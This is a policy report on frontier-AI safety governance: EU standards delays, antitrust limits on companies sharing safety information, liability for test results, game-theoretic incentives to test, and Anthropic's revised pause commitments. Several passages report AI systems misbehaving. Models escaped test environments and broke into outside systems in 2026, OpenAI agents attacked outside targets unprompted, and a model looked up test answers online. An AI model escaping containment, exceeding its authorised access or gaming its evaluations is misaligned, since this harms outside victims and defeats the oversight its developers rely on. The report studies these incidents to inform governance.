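The European standards for high-risk AI systems have been slow too. The Commission made its formal request in May 2023 and set a deadline of 30 April 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came more than fourteen months late, in July 2026. The AI Act originally scheduled the duties for most high-risk uses to start on 2 August 2026. Companies would have had three weeks to study that standard, and no standards on most other subjects.

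Europe has tried both to publish standards sooner and to delay the duties that depend on them. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to let a draft go straight to publication after a successful public enquiry, without the usual final vote. This saves time but gives national bodies less opportunity to object. The next month, the Commission proposed to link the start of the duties to the availability of standards, with December 2027 as the latest date for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay would give companies more time but leave the public without the law's protection for longer.

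The code of practice for general-purpose models was written through a quicker process. Independent experts chaired the drafting, which began on 30 September 2024 and involved nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere. They published drafts in November, December and March. The final text was due on 2 May 2025 and came out on 10 July, a little over nine months after drafting started and about three weeks before the duties began.

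The code was drafted quickly, but its contents were still disputed. Civil society groups protested when the third draft made it optional for developers to consider several risks, including some to fundamental rights. Authors and publishers found the copyright commitments too weak. Meta refused to sign the final code and argued that it went further than the law.

The drafters probably also saved time by leaving the most difficult numbers unspecified. Ziosi and colleagues note that a developer may express its risk estimate as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or just a word such as "moderate". The code requires developers to set and apply criteria for acceptable risk but sets no common limit. Two signatories can therefore follow the same procedure and reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models.

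### The case for and against early standards

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments start early with the safeguards people already agree on, then learn from experience and strengthen the rules as models improve. While governments wait, each company writes its own rules, customers and regulators cannot compare them, and a developer can quietly weaken its own. A common text would at least make such a change visible. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in early common rules, since a single set is cheaper for a large company than many different ones, and OpenAI can influence the first version.

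On the other hand, a standard can entrench a poor practice. Once auditors have learned to check a test and companies have built software for it, they have reasons to keep it even if it no longer suits current models. Developers may also aim for the passing score instead of safety. If Anthropic's three-month testing interval had become an international standard in 2023, every developer might still be rushing its tests to meet it. Early standards also tend to reflect the methods of companies that can afford to send people to standards meetings.

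These arguments apply to different parts of a requirement. The duty to test, report the method and name who decides is unlikely to become obsolete soon, so a slow standards body could write it down now. The hacking tasks and passing score could go in a separate document that a smaller group updates every few months. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) takes a similar approach. The company wants developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, but expects the detailed guidelines to change.

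Such a division gives a lot of power to whoever updates the second document. The group could weaken the test a little at a time, so it should publish every change with its reasons. Stelling and colleagues found that companies had not always justified changes that weakened their frameworks. The group could also fail to agree on an update, and the standard would need a rule for that case. If an outdated cyberattack test lapses, developers who dislike it have an incentive to delay its replacement. If no model can be released until a new test is ready, the developers will want one quickly, but any member can block a rival's launch by withholding agreement.

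## Sharing information despite antitrust, liability and secrecy

A group that updates the cyberattack test every few months needs to know how the last version failed. One developer may have noticed that its model looked up the puzzle answers online. Another may have sold a model that passed the test and then helped a gang break into a bank. For the group to fix the test, both developers would have to tell competitors something embarrassing or valuable.

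| Information | What rivals could do with it | Why a company might hold it back |
|---|---|---|
| Test methods | Run the same tasks with the same tools and number of attempts | The tasks may contain dangerous instructions |
| Results | Agree on the score that should delay a model | A score shows how good an unreleased product is, and may turn up in a lawsuit |
| Incidents | Add a task for the failure that the test missed | Victims may sue and customers may leave |
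| Security threats | Block an attacker who has moved on to them | A warning may expose the company's own weaknesses |

Some of this sharing already happens. In 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to tell one another about vulnerabilities (such as a new trick for getting past a model's refusals), threats and worrying capabilities specific to frontier AI. The members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, or any start-up, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*.

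The arrangement has not dealt with distillation, in which someone puts huge numbers of questions to a model and trains another model on the answers. Each American company sees only part of such a campaign, so comparing suspicious accounts and network addresses would help. Yet the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, testified that because of antitrust law, members had been cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it.

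### What American law allows rivals to agree on

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing, as *per se* violations, which they condemn without examining their effects. They judge most other agreements by the rule of reason. The plaintiff must show that the companies have market power, meaning the ability to restrict output or charge monopoly prices, and that the agreement harms competition. The companies can reply that it also helps competition, for example by giving customers better products, and the court weighs the benefits against the harm.

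An agreement that restricts competition is hard to defend on safety grounds alone. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an engineers' association had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering endangers the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because it treated competition itself as the problem. An unnamed antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the decision arguably prevents courts from weighing safety against lost competition at all.

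Antitrust law gives standards bodies more freedom. In *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp (2026) counts about 600 private standards bodies in the United States and describes the law as very tolerant of them. Courts apply the rule of reason to a genuine standard. A body that covers a whole industry usually has market power, so the case tends to depend on how the body behaved.

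Hovenkamp's leading example is *Eliason*. The National Sanitation Foundation set manufacturing standards for commercial refrigerators and rejected one company's design. The company sued and lost. Manufacturers could read the requirements before putting a product on the market, the requirements were objectively reasonable, and states could use them in their own safety rules. To win, the company had to show that the foundation discriminated against it or that the whole process was manifestly anticompetitive and unreasonable.

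In two other cases, competitors misused the standard-setting process. In *Allied Tube*, the National Fire Protection Association, whose standards many building codes follow, was considering whether to approve plastic tubing for electrical wires. Makers of steel tubing got members to vote against it regardless of its merits. The association later reversed its decision under threat of antitrust action, and plastic tubing is now common. In *Hydrolevel*, competitors used false statements to get part of an engineering society to disapprove a rival's boiler safety device. The Supreme Court held the society liable, so a body that writes AI standards would have good reason to watch its committees.

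### Three agreements about the cyberattack test

A developer that decides on its own to publish its test scores has made no agreement with anyone. An agreement to publish scores in a common format would probably also survive the rule of reason. The antitrust risk comes from sharing commercial plans along with the scores. If a company tells its rivals that its next model solved 31 puzzles in a test and will go on sale in March at half the present price, they can adjust their own plans, even though they need neither the date nor the price to improve a test.

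**Adopting a common test** is ordinary standard-setting, and *Eliason* suggests courts would defer to a body with clear criteria and a fair procedure. Hovenkamp thinks members may even lawfully agree not to deploy a product the body has identified as unsafe. The body could still face an antitrust claim if companies with closed models wrote a rule that no open-weight developer could meet. Such a rule may have a real safety reason, since nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. The body would need to record that reason and give open-weight developers a fair hearing.

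**Delaying releases together.** Suppose the companies instead agree that none of them will release anything before June, whatever the test shows. Hovenkamp calls such an agreement "naked", because it restrains innovation without any standard behind it. He considers it unlikely to work because companies that maximise profit cannot be trusted to choose the best pace for society. He cites a case, settled in 1969, in which the Justice Department accused American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. A joint slowdown in AI could also hold back safety research. Hovenkamp does allow that a grave enough threat might change the courts' attitude.

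A lawsuit may soon test how far AI companies can coordinate a slowdown without breaking the law. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. As Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, they claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, reducing the value of paid subscriptions. Much of the alleged coordination took place in public. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September calling for a coordinated slowdown, and leaders of the other three companies responded favourably the same day. The subscribers don't object to a company slowing down on its own, so they will have to show that a few public statements amount to an agreement, which may be difficult.

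### How much of the fear is justified

Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that companies do not need to wait for one. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* that by mid-September, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had been working together on safety for several weeks. Evan Miller, a lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate suggests.

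Still, a company lawyer who is unsure of the law has good reason to block sharing. A plaintiff who wins an American antitrust case can collect three times their losses, while the lawyer gets little credit for a useful exchange about hacking puzzles. The Just Security article reports that employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' caution, but only off the record. Its writers helped develop the proposed exemption, so they have an interest in making the obstacle look large.

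They also explain why the usual ways of reducing antitrust risk work poorly for AI. In late 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. A company can ask either agency for an opinion on a specific plan, but the answer often takes months. One law gives registered research ventures some protection, but it suits formal contracts better than a quick call between two engineers who have found the same flaw.

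### The Banks–Schiff exemption

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 to make more cooperation clearly legal. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) lists six kinds of risk, including AI that substantially helps someone develop or deploy a cyber weapon, AI that escapes oversight, and the theft of models by hostile states. It would protect companies that do either of two things:

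- exchange information or assistance about such a risk in good faith and exclusively for security
- agree to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI exclusively to reduce such a risk, if they first notify the Justice Department in writing.

A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and exclusively for the permitted purpose, meaning that no more than an insubstantial part of what it did served any other purpose. A company that received information would also need internal controls, for instance to keep a rival's test results from its sales staff.

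An agreement to hold back models that fail the cyberattack test would fit the second category, but an agreement to hold back every model until the slowest company caught up would not if its real purpose was to protect that company's sales. Most actual agreements would be harder to classify, because a market leader can sincerely fear an attack and also profit from the delay.

The safeguards are weaker for joint delays than for sharing. The bill lists conduct that the protection for sharing does not permit, namely price-fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts and exchanges of price information, but it has no such list for delays. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department of a delay but would not need its approval. The department could go to court to stop the delay if the companies failed to prove their purpose, or if the delay would probably increase the overall risk. The notice would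 stay confidential, so a start-up hurt by the delay might not know about it.

The Senate sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105* (2026). Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had also secured a narrow exemption earlier in the year in the annual defence legislation, a quicker route. Even so, Kitson thought in mid-September that AI legislation had little chance of passing before the end of 2026.

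The proposal has opponents in both camps. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, personally distrusts companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at once, and suspects them of seeking "barriers to entry" to keep out new competitors. The Republican senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request a ruse.

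Most of the experts polled by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, also opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. One recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another pointed out that agencies can amend or withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can amend a statute.

The main weakness of guidance is that it binds only the agencies that issue it, so it would not have stopped the four subscribers from suing. Companies had a similar problem with sharing information about ordinary cyberattacks. The agencies declared in 2014 that antitrust law should not prevent such sharing, but enough doubt remained that Congress passed an exemption the next year. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a stopgap measure keeps that exemption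 in place only until 11 December 2026.

Congress could pass either half of the Banks–Schiff bill without the other. Sharing test methods and warnings poses little risk to competition, and the 2015 law offers a model for protecting such sharing. Joint delays need an exemption far more, because present law probably forbids many of them, but abuse of that exemption would also harm customers more.

European law handles the trade-off differently. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but exempts those that contribute to better products or to technical or economic progress, as long as consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restriction is necessary, and substantial competition remains. The companies must prove that their agreement meets all these conditions. In 1999, the European Commission used the exemption to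 let makers of washing machines jointly stop selling the least efficient ones, partly because of the benefit to the environment. AI developers could make a similar argument for a common safety test, though an exemption under EU law would not protect them from lawsuits in the United States.

### When a test result becomes evidence

Even a complete antitrust exemption would leave companies exposed to ordinary lawsuits. Suppose a developer's testers report that a new model can help attack hospitals, the company then releases it, and a criminal uses it to shut down a hospital's computers. If the hospital sues in an American court, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before the trial. The testers' report would help to show that the company knew about the danger, and a jury that thinks the company consciously ignored it may award punitive damages. If nobody had run the test,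 the hospital would have to argue that the company should have known.

Because a plaintiff can seek safety test reports in a lawsuit, a cautious lawyer might advise testers to write less down, or not to look for problems. Sharing a report increases the legal risk, because the plaintiff can also seek it from any rival that has a copy.

But not knowing about a risk is also a weak defence. Courts compare a company with a reasonably careful one, so following industry practice may not be enough. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios to receive the weather forecast, even though such radios were not yet standard equipment. Once several developers run the same cyberattack test, a company that skips it will struggle to justify that decision. A company that ran the test and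 acted on the result can use its records as evidence that it took care.

Whether liability encourages testing depends partly on what the company can do about a bad result. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of a serious flaw, and such a flaw has a 20% chance of causing $1 billion in damage. If the company doesn't test, it would lose the resulting lawsuit 30% of the time, so it expects to pay $6 million. A test costs $3 million. If a $10 million repair always removes the flaw, testing and any needed repair cost $4 million on average, which is $2 million less than the company expects to pay without testing.

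Now suppose the repair only halves the chance of damage, and the company releases the model anyway. With the test report as evidence, it would lose in court 90% of the time, so it expects to pay $9 million in damages on top of the $4 million. The test halves the expected harm to the public, but the company would have saved $7 million by skipping it. Holding the model back would avoid the lawsuit but lose the sales.

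Current lawsuits give companies reason to worry about liability. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in a California court. They allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with their son and that the company cut short safety testing to release GPT-4o sooner. OpenAI denies responsibility for the death. It introduced parental controls that September, and more families sued in November. Internal records could be important evidence in such a case because they may show whether a company's public assurances matched what its staff had found.

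Lawmakers have proposed changing liability in opposite directions. A House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. An Illinois bill would protect developers from suits over certain large-scale harms. OpenAI supported it and Anthropic opposed it, according to ChatAI's *AI Giants Battle Over Illinois Bill That Shields Companies From Liability* (2026). A broad shield would give developers less to fear from a bad test result, but it would also remove much of their financial incentive to act on it.

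Protected disclosure is a compromise that shields some safety reports without ending liability. Pilots have a protected way to report their own mistakes, and since 2005 American law has generally kept hospitals' reports to designated patient-safety organisations out of court. An injured patient can still sue and use the ordinary medical records. A similar rule for AI could protect the analysis that a developer sends to a sharing body but leave the original test logs available to plaintiffs. The rule would have to prevent companies from hiding ordinary records by sending them to the body. The Banks–Schiff bill offers no such protection, because its exemption covers only antitrust claims.

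### Trade secrets and dangerous knowledge

Companies also withhold information to protect trade secrets. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because competitors don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A technique for getting a model to perform at its best in a hacking test could qualify, since it might also improve the company's products. Publishing the technique would permanently end its secrecy, but a confidentiality agreement can let a few outsiders use it. Most such secrets also lose their value once rivals catch up.

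Information can also be dangerous to share even if it has no commercial value, such as a working attack on a hospital's software. A contract gives little protection if one recipient leaks the attack. Security researchers often warn the maker of faulty software privately and publish the details after the maker fixes it. This works less well for a method of removing the safeguards from an open-weight model, because nobody can fix all the copies.

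For the cyberattack test, developers could publish the general method and the scores but give the tasks only to approved testers, which would also keep future models from training on the answers. They could send details of a live threat only to the companies and authorities able to stop it. A company might still label an embarrassing result "dangerous" to avoid publishing it, but an outside evaluator with access to the material could check the label.

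The need for secrecy can conflict with antitrust law. Publishing safety information raises fewer antitrust concerns, because start-ups and customers learn as much as the market leaders do. Security engineers would rather tell as few people as possible, but a closed circle of the largest companies can look like a cartel. A neutral intermediary could collect the raw results, remove product plans and pass on only the warnings. Government could also help. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a proposal for federal guidance that would also bring companies together to discuss defence against cyberattacks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have discussed an industry standards body of their own, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*.

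### The dismissals at OpenAI

Rules about sensitive information also affect what employees dare to tell outsiders. In April 2024, OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner, who had worked on AI safety there, gave his side that June in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. OpenAI has said that the concerns he raised internally did not lead to his departure.

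Aschenbrenner said the alleged leak was a document of ideas about future safety and security measures. He had sent it to three outside researchers for comment after removing what he considered sensitive, and he said such sharing was normal at OpenAI. He had also given board members a memo that criticised the company's security. He said OpenAI told him this memo was why it dismissed him instead of giving him a warning.

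The two accounts partly overlap. A company can allow its staff to consult outsiders and still object to their sharing a particular document, but it can also use a confidentiality rule to punish unwelcome candour. The public cannot tell which happened here without knowing exactly what Aschenbrenner sent and what the policy allowed. A colleague deciding whether to send METR a worrying test result faces the same uncertainty, and sending nothing is the safest choice for that person's career.

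Whistleblower laws offer only limited help. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities or to suitable people inside the company, but it doesn't list outside evaluators as recipients. Developers could address part of the problem in their contracts with evaluators by specifying what kinds of information staff may share without asking first and who decides about the rest.

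## Getting rival companies and countries to adopt a practice

Even if developers have a good cyberattack test and their lawyers let them discuss it, each company must still decide whether to run it, knowing that if its model fails, it will have to hold the model back while competitors keep selling theirs. Participants in the 2023 workshop were referring to this problem when they listed collective action problems and incentives to race as obstacles. A numerical example shows how the two work.

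### Two companies and one test

The invented figures below show what each outcome is worth to one of two developers with similar models, after counting sales, costs and any damage from attacks.

| | The rival tests | The rival skips the test |
|---|---|---|
| The company tests | 6 | 2 |
| The company skips the test | 8 | 3 |

If both companies test, attacks are rare and each gets a payoff of 6. If only one tests, it launches late and gets 2, while its rival gains the customers and gets 8. If neither tests, attacks damage both businesses and each gets 3.

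If a company expects its rival to test, it gets 8 by skipping the test and 6 by testing. If it expects the rival to skip, it gets 3 by skipping and 2 by testing. Skipping is better in both cases. The rival faces the same choice, so both skip and get 3, although both would have preferred the 6 they would get if both tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can arise even when neither company is reckless or doubts that the test works.

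An expected penalty above 2 for skipping makes testing the better choice whatever the rival does. If the rival tests, a company that skips ends up with less than the 6 it would get by testing, and if the rival also skips, a penalty above 1 is enough. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught, so if inspectors catch one offender in four, the fine must exceed 8. If each point were worth $10 million, the fine would have to exceed $80 million, compared with New York's maximum of $3 million.

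If the penalty is too small, such as 1.5, a company that skips testing gets 6.5 if its rival tests but only 1.5 if its rival also skips. Each company then wants to do the opposite of the other, so one will probably test while the other skips and profits.

Companies also meet more than once. Suppose each keeps testing as long as the other does, and stops for good if the other ever skips. A company that skips gains 2 in that round and loses 3 in every later one. If q is the chance that another round follows, testing is worth at least as much as skipping when

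6/(1 − q) ≥ 8 + 3q/(1 − q)

which holds whenever q is at least 0.4. So rivals could keep up a common test without any regulator, provided that each can see what the other does and expects to compete again. The second condition is shaky in AI. A company that thinks the next model will decide the race has little reason to worry about later rounds, so people with short timelines may be the most alarmed about the danger and also the least able to trust one another.

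### When testing pays

The dilemma depends on the assumed payoffs, and real payoffs may differ. The table shows one company's payoffs in the original game and in three variations.

| Situation | Both test | It tests alone | It skips alone | Neither tests | Its best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 6 | 2 | 8 | 3 | Skip |
| Expected penalty of 3 for skipping | 6 | 2 | 5 | 0 | Test |
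| Customers move business worth 3 to a company that tests alone | 6 | 5 | 5 | 3 | Test |
| One untested model causes an accident that costs each company 3 | 6 | −1 | 5 | 0 | Whatever the rival does |

In the last row, a single accident hurts every company, perhaps because the public stops trusting AI altogether. Nuclear operators came to see their reputations as shared in this way. In this case, each company is willing to test if it is sure the other will, so exchanging credible promises could be enough to get both to test, whereas promises alone would change nothing in the original game.

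Customer pressure is less reliable for the cyberattack test than for many other precautions. A bank will pay more for a model that does not leak the bank's data, but the victim of a cyberattack is usually someone other than the customer. Employees may care more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few recruits have done so, he reports, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this strategy a "race to the top".

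Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but suspects that some job candidates name a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals a false idea of what attracts staff. His more serious objection starts from Amodei's concession that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Anthropic therefore encourages others both to copy its precautions and to build more powerful models, which is a poor trade for anyone who thinks, as Mowshowitz does, that even Anthropic's precautions fall far short.

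### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Companies have a reason to cooperate against a disaster that would hurt them all, but they may cooperate less when they don't know what would trigger it. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this idea in a game modelled on climate change. Groups of ten players could pay into a common pool, and everyone lost money if the total missed a threshold. Groups that knew the threshold was 150 tokens usually reached it. Groups that knew only that it lay between 100 and 200 paid in far less. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) applies this research to AI and stresses that cooperation collapses even among players who want it and understand the stakes.

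Suppose ten companies can each buy units of safety work at a cost of 1, and a disaster would cost each of them 30. If everyone knows that 50 units prevent the disaster and each company buys five, nobody wants to cut back, since a company that drops one unit saves 1 and loses 30. But suppose the number needed is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 100. Each unit then lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth 3 to the ten companies together but only 0.3 to the company that buys it, so no company will buy one for its own benefit.

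If researchers could narrow the range to between 41 and 60, each unit in that range would lower the chance by five points and be worth 1.5 to the company that buys it. The companies could then sustain cooperation, though each would still need some confidence that the others would do their share of the first 40 units. In this example, cooperation becomes sustainable once the range covers fewer than 30 values.

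Mengesha instead attributes the collapse to players' doubts about each other. In his account, players who are unsure of the threshold also become unsure what others will do, so each expects the joint effort to fail. Both explanations may be right, and they call for different remedies. Better science would narrow the range, while Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud providers and governments file what they would do in given emergencies. Neither would be easy. METR and Anthropic already have trouble telling whether a model has crossed a threshold, and companies like to keep their plans vague because this gives them more room to negotiate with regulators and competitors. The laboratory results are also only a rough guide, since the players had small sums at stake and AI companies have billions. Still, the experiments suggest that research on evaluation criteria could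 improve the test and might also make rivals more willing to adopt it.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Some developers' safety frameworks allow them to relax their safeguards in response to what rivals do. According to GovAI, Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor moving so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version was much broader, and said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if any other developer had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. In that case, Anthropic would also press the US government to regulate. Frameworks that judge marginal risk against what rivals have already released have a similar effect.

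Such a clause protects a careful company from getting the payoff of 2. But if every company has one, the least careful developer can release the others from their promises. Mengesha welcomes conditions that companies state openly in advance, but objects that this one only permits weaker protection and doesn't strengthen anyone's response.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Its new policy separates what the company will do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic said it was responding to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told *TIME* that stopping "wouldn't actually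 help anyone", according to Futurism.

Anthropic gave three main reasons in the announcement. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the tests could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time such studies were finished. This uncertainty weakened the company's case for asking others to act. Second, political interest had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Third, some of the strongest protections might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. A report by the research organisation RAND had described its highest security level for AI models, designed to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

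The revised policy contains three commitments that depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it can |
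| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost or less | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

A model counts as "highly capable" only if it could, roughly, replace or greatly speed up large teams of top researchers in fields such as weapons development or AI. Anthropic also makes no commitment to delay in the most obvious case, where several companies are close together and one of them is careless. A promise to match careful rivals suits a game in which every company wants to test if the others do, but one careless rival cancels the promise, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies.

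GovAI's first reaction was rather negative. Its researchers thought that dropping the pledge made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a convincing warning because it required a sacrifice, whereas a report of high risk would attract less attention if the company carried on. They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They saw room for more unconditional commitments that would demand little of Anthropic, such as a minimum number of safety staff or board approval before the release of very capable models.

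They ended up more favourable, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. The old policy had also given Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards. They thought an honest statement of what the company would do was better than a promise it would not keep. That is a fair defence of rewriting the policy in 2026, but it does little to excuse Anthropic's failure to correct the earlier impression that the pledge was firm.

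There is also evidence in this history that practices can spread without a penalty. Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published broadly similar frameworks, and some companies later added similar filters to block help with biological weapons. Anthropic says it introduced its own stronger protections in May 2025 at reasonable cost. Copying a rival's framework or filter is much less burdensome than holding back a model, and so far the less burdensome precautions have spread most.

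### Amodei's plan to slow down together

Seven months after Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause, its chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons. AI was advancing much faster because AI systems had begun to help build their successors, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets without being asked to. He feared that within six to twelve months, a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

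Amodei does not want to halt training. His plan is to give companies time to make each model safe and outside evaluators time to confirm it:

1. Each frontier company lets outside evaluators work inside it with access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. The United States and other democracies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify it.

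Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately, whatever its competitors did, but the other steps need partners. This division fits the payoff example quite well, because an on-site evaluator is a small burden compared with a late launch and lets rivals see whether the company keeps its word. Amodei also argues that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work without their giving up their commercial position or the United States giving up its lead. He considers the extra time more useful now than in 2023, when calls for a pause first became prominent, because researchers can learn far more about deception and loss of control from today's models.

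In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial incentives are driving a race to the bottom and believes that Amodei means what he writes. But he thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was ahead in the race and not worried enough to postpone its stock market listing. He also thinks that monitoring fails without government penalties. Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent, but they work inside banks because the law puts them there.

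In his second essay, published at the end of November, Amodei moved towards that position by proposing legislation. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he is open to two ways of slowing development: limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research, or blocking new models until the matching safeguards exist. He prefers the second because it rewards safety work. A cap on computing power would slow careful and careless companies equally, while a block that ends when the safeguards are ready gives both a reason to finish them.

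### What the incidents of 2026 changed

In the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped internal test environments, and some broke into real systems outside them while pursuing their tasks. Because several developers had the same kind of failure, each could see that its own tests might fail the same way. Amodei urged every frontier company to act as if the worst of the incidents had happened to it.

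OpenAI did change some of its behaviour. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council that month that the company would slow down, as Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

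These pauses are weaker evidence of cooperation than they may seem. A company whose model has evaded its controls has good reason to stop and repair them, even if no rival does the same. An eleven-day pause is also a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a generation of models. To show that the incidents had changed the incentives between companies, one of them would have to accept a delay without a new failure of its own.

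Anthropic came closer on 30 November, when it decided to put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve alignment and protect the model from theft. It may extend the delay in January. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Amodei called the decision proactive and denied that an incident had triggered it. The company was also moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work. Nolan and ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) describe a delay in training, but Johnson writes that the company put off a public release and limited use by its staff.

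Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. This is some evidence that investors don't always punish caution, but it covers only one morning's trading in a company that had been public for less than two weeks. Rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption had also circulated over the weekend, so some buyers may have been attracted by the power of its models. Investors may even have taken the delay as a sign that the next model would be very capable.

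Anthropic's record did not reassure its critics. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months, some because they thought it had pushed the industry closer to AI that improves itself. More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. They objected that the company leading on safety in the "race to the top" was also setting the pace, which a six-week delay does not change.

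Public anger may change incentives more than the incidents themselves did. Johnson describes a broad voter backlash against AI in the November 2026 midterm elections, and the House Democratic leader had promised to make AI regulation a priority for a new majority. A company that expects binding rules within a year or two gives up less by adopting a practice now, and may hope to influence the rules by doing so.

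### The United States and China

Companies often justify speed by pointing to rivals, and countries make the same argument. Amodei rejects a full stop to AI development partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". If all American companies ran the cyberattack test and Chinese companies did not, American buyers and attackers could turn to Chinese models. American politicians who oppose safety rules can therefore argue that these rules would help China, and a company can cite the lack of rules as its reason for not slowing down.

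Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks the danger of a Chinese lead has been asserted more than demonstrated. He asks which capabilities a country would have to lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination when industry, energy and alliances also matter. Even a short test is dangerous if a lead of a few weeks decides everything, but a country has time for many tests if a lead takes years to matter. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other means of holding China back.

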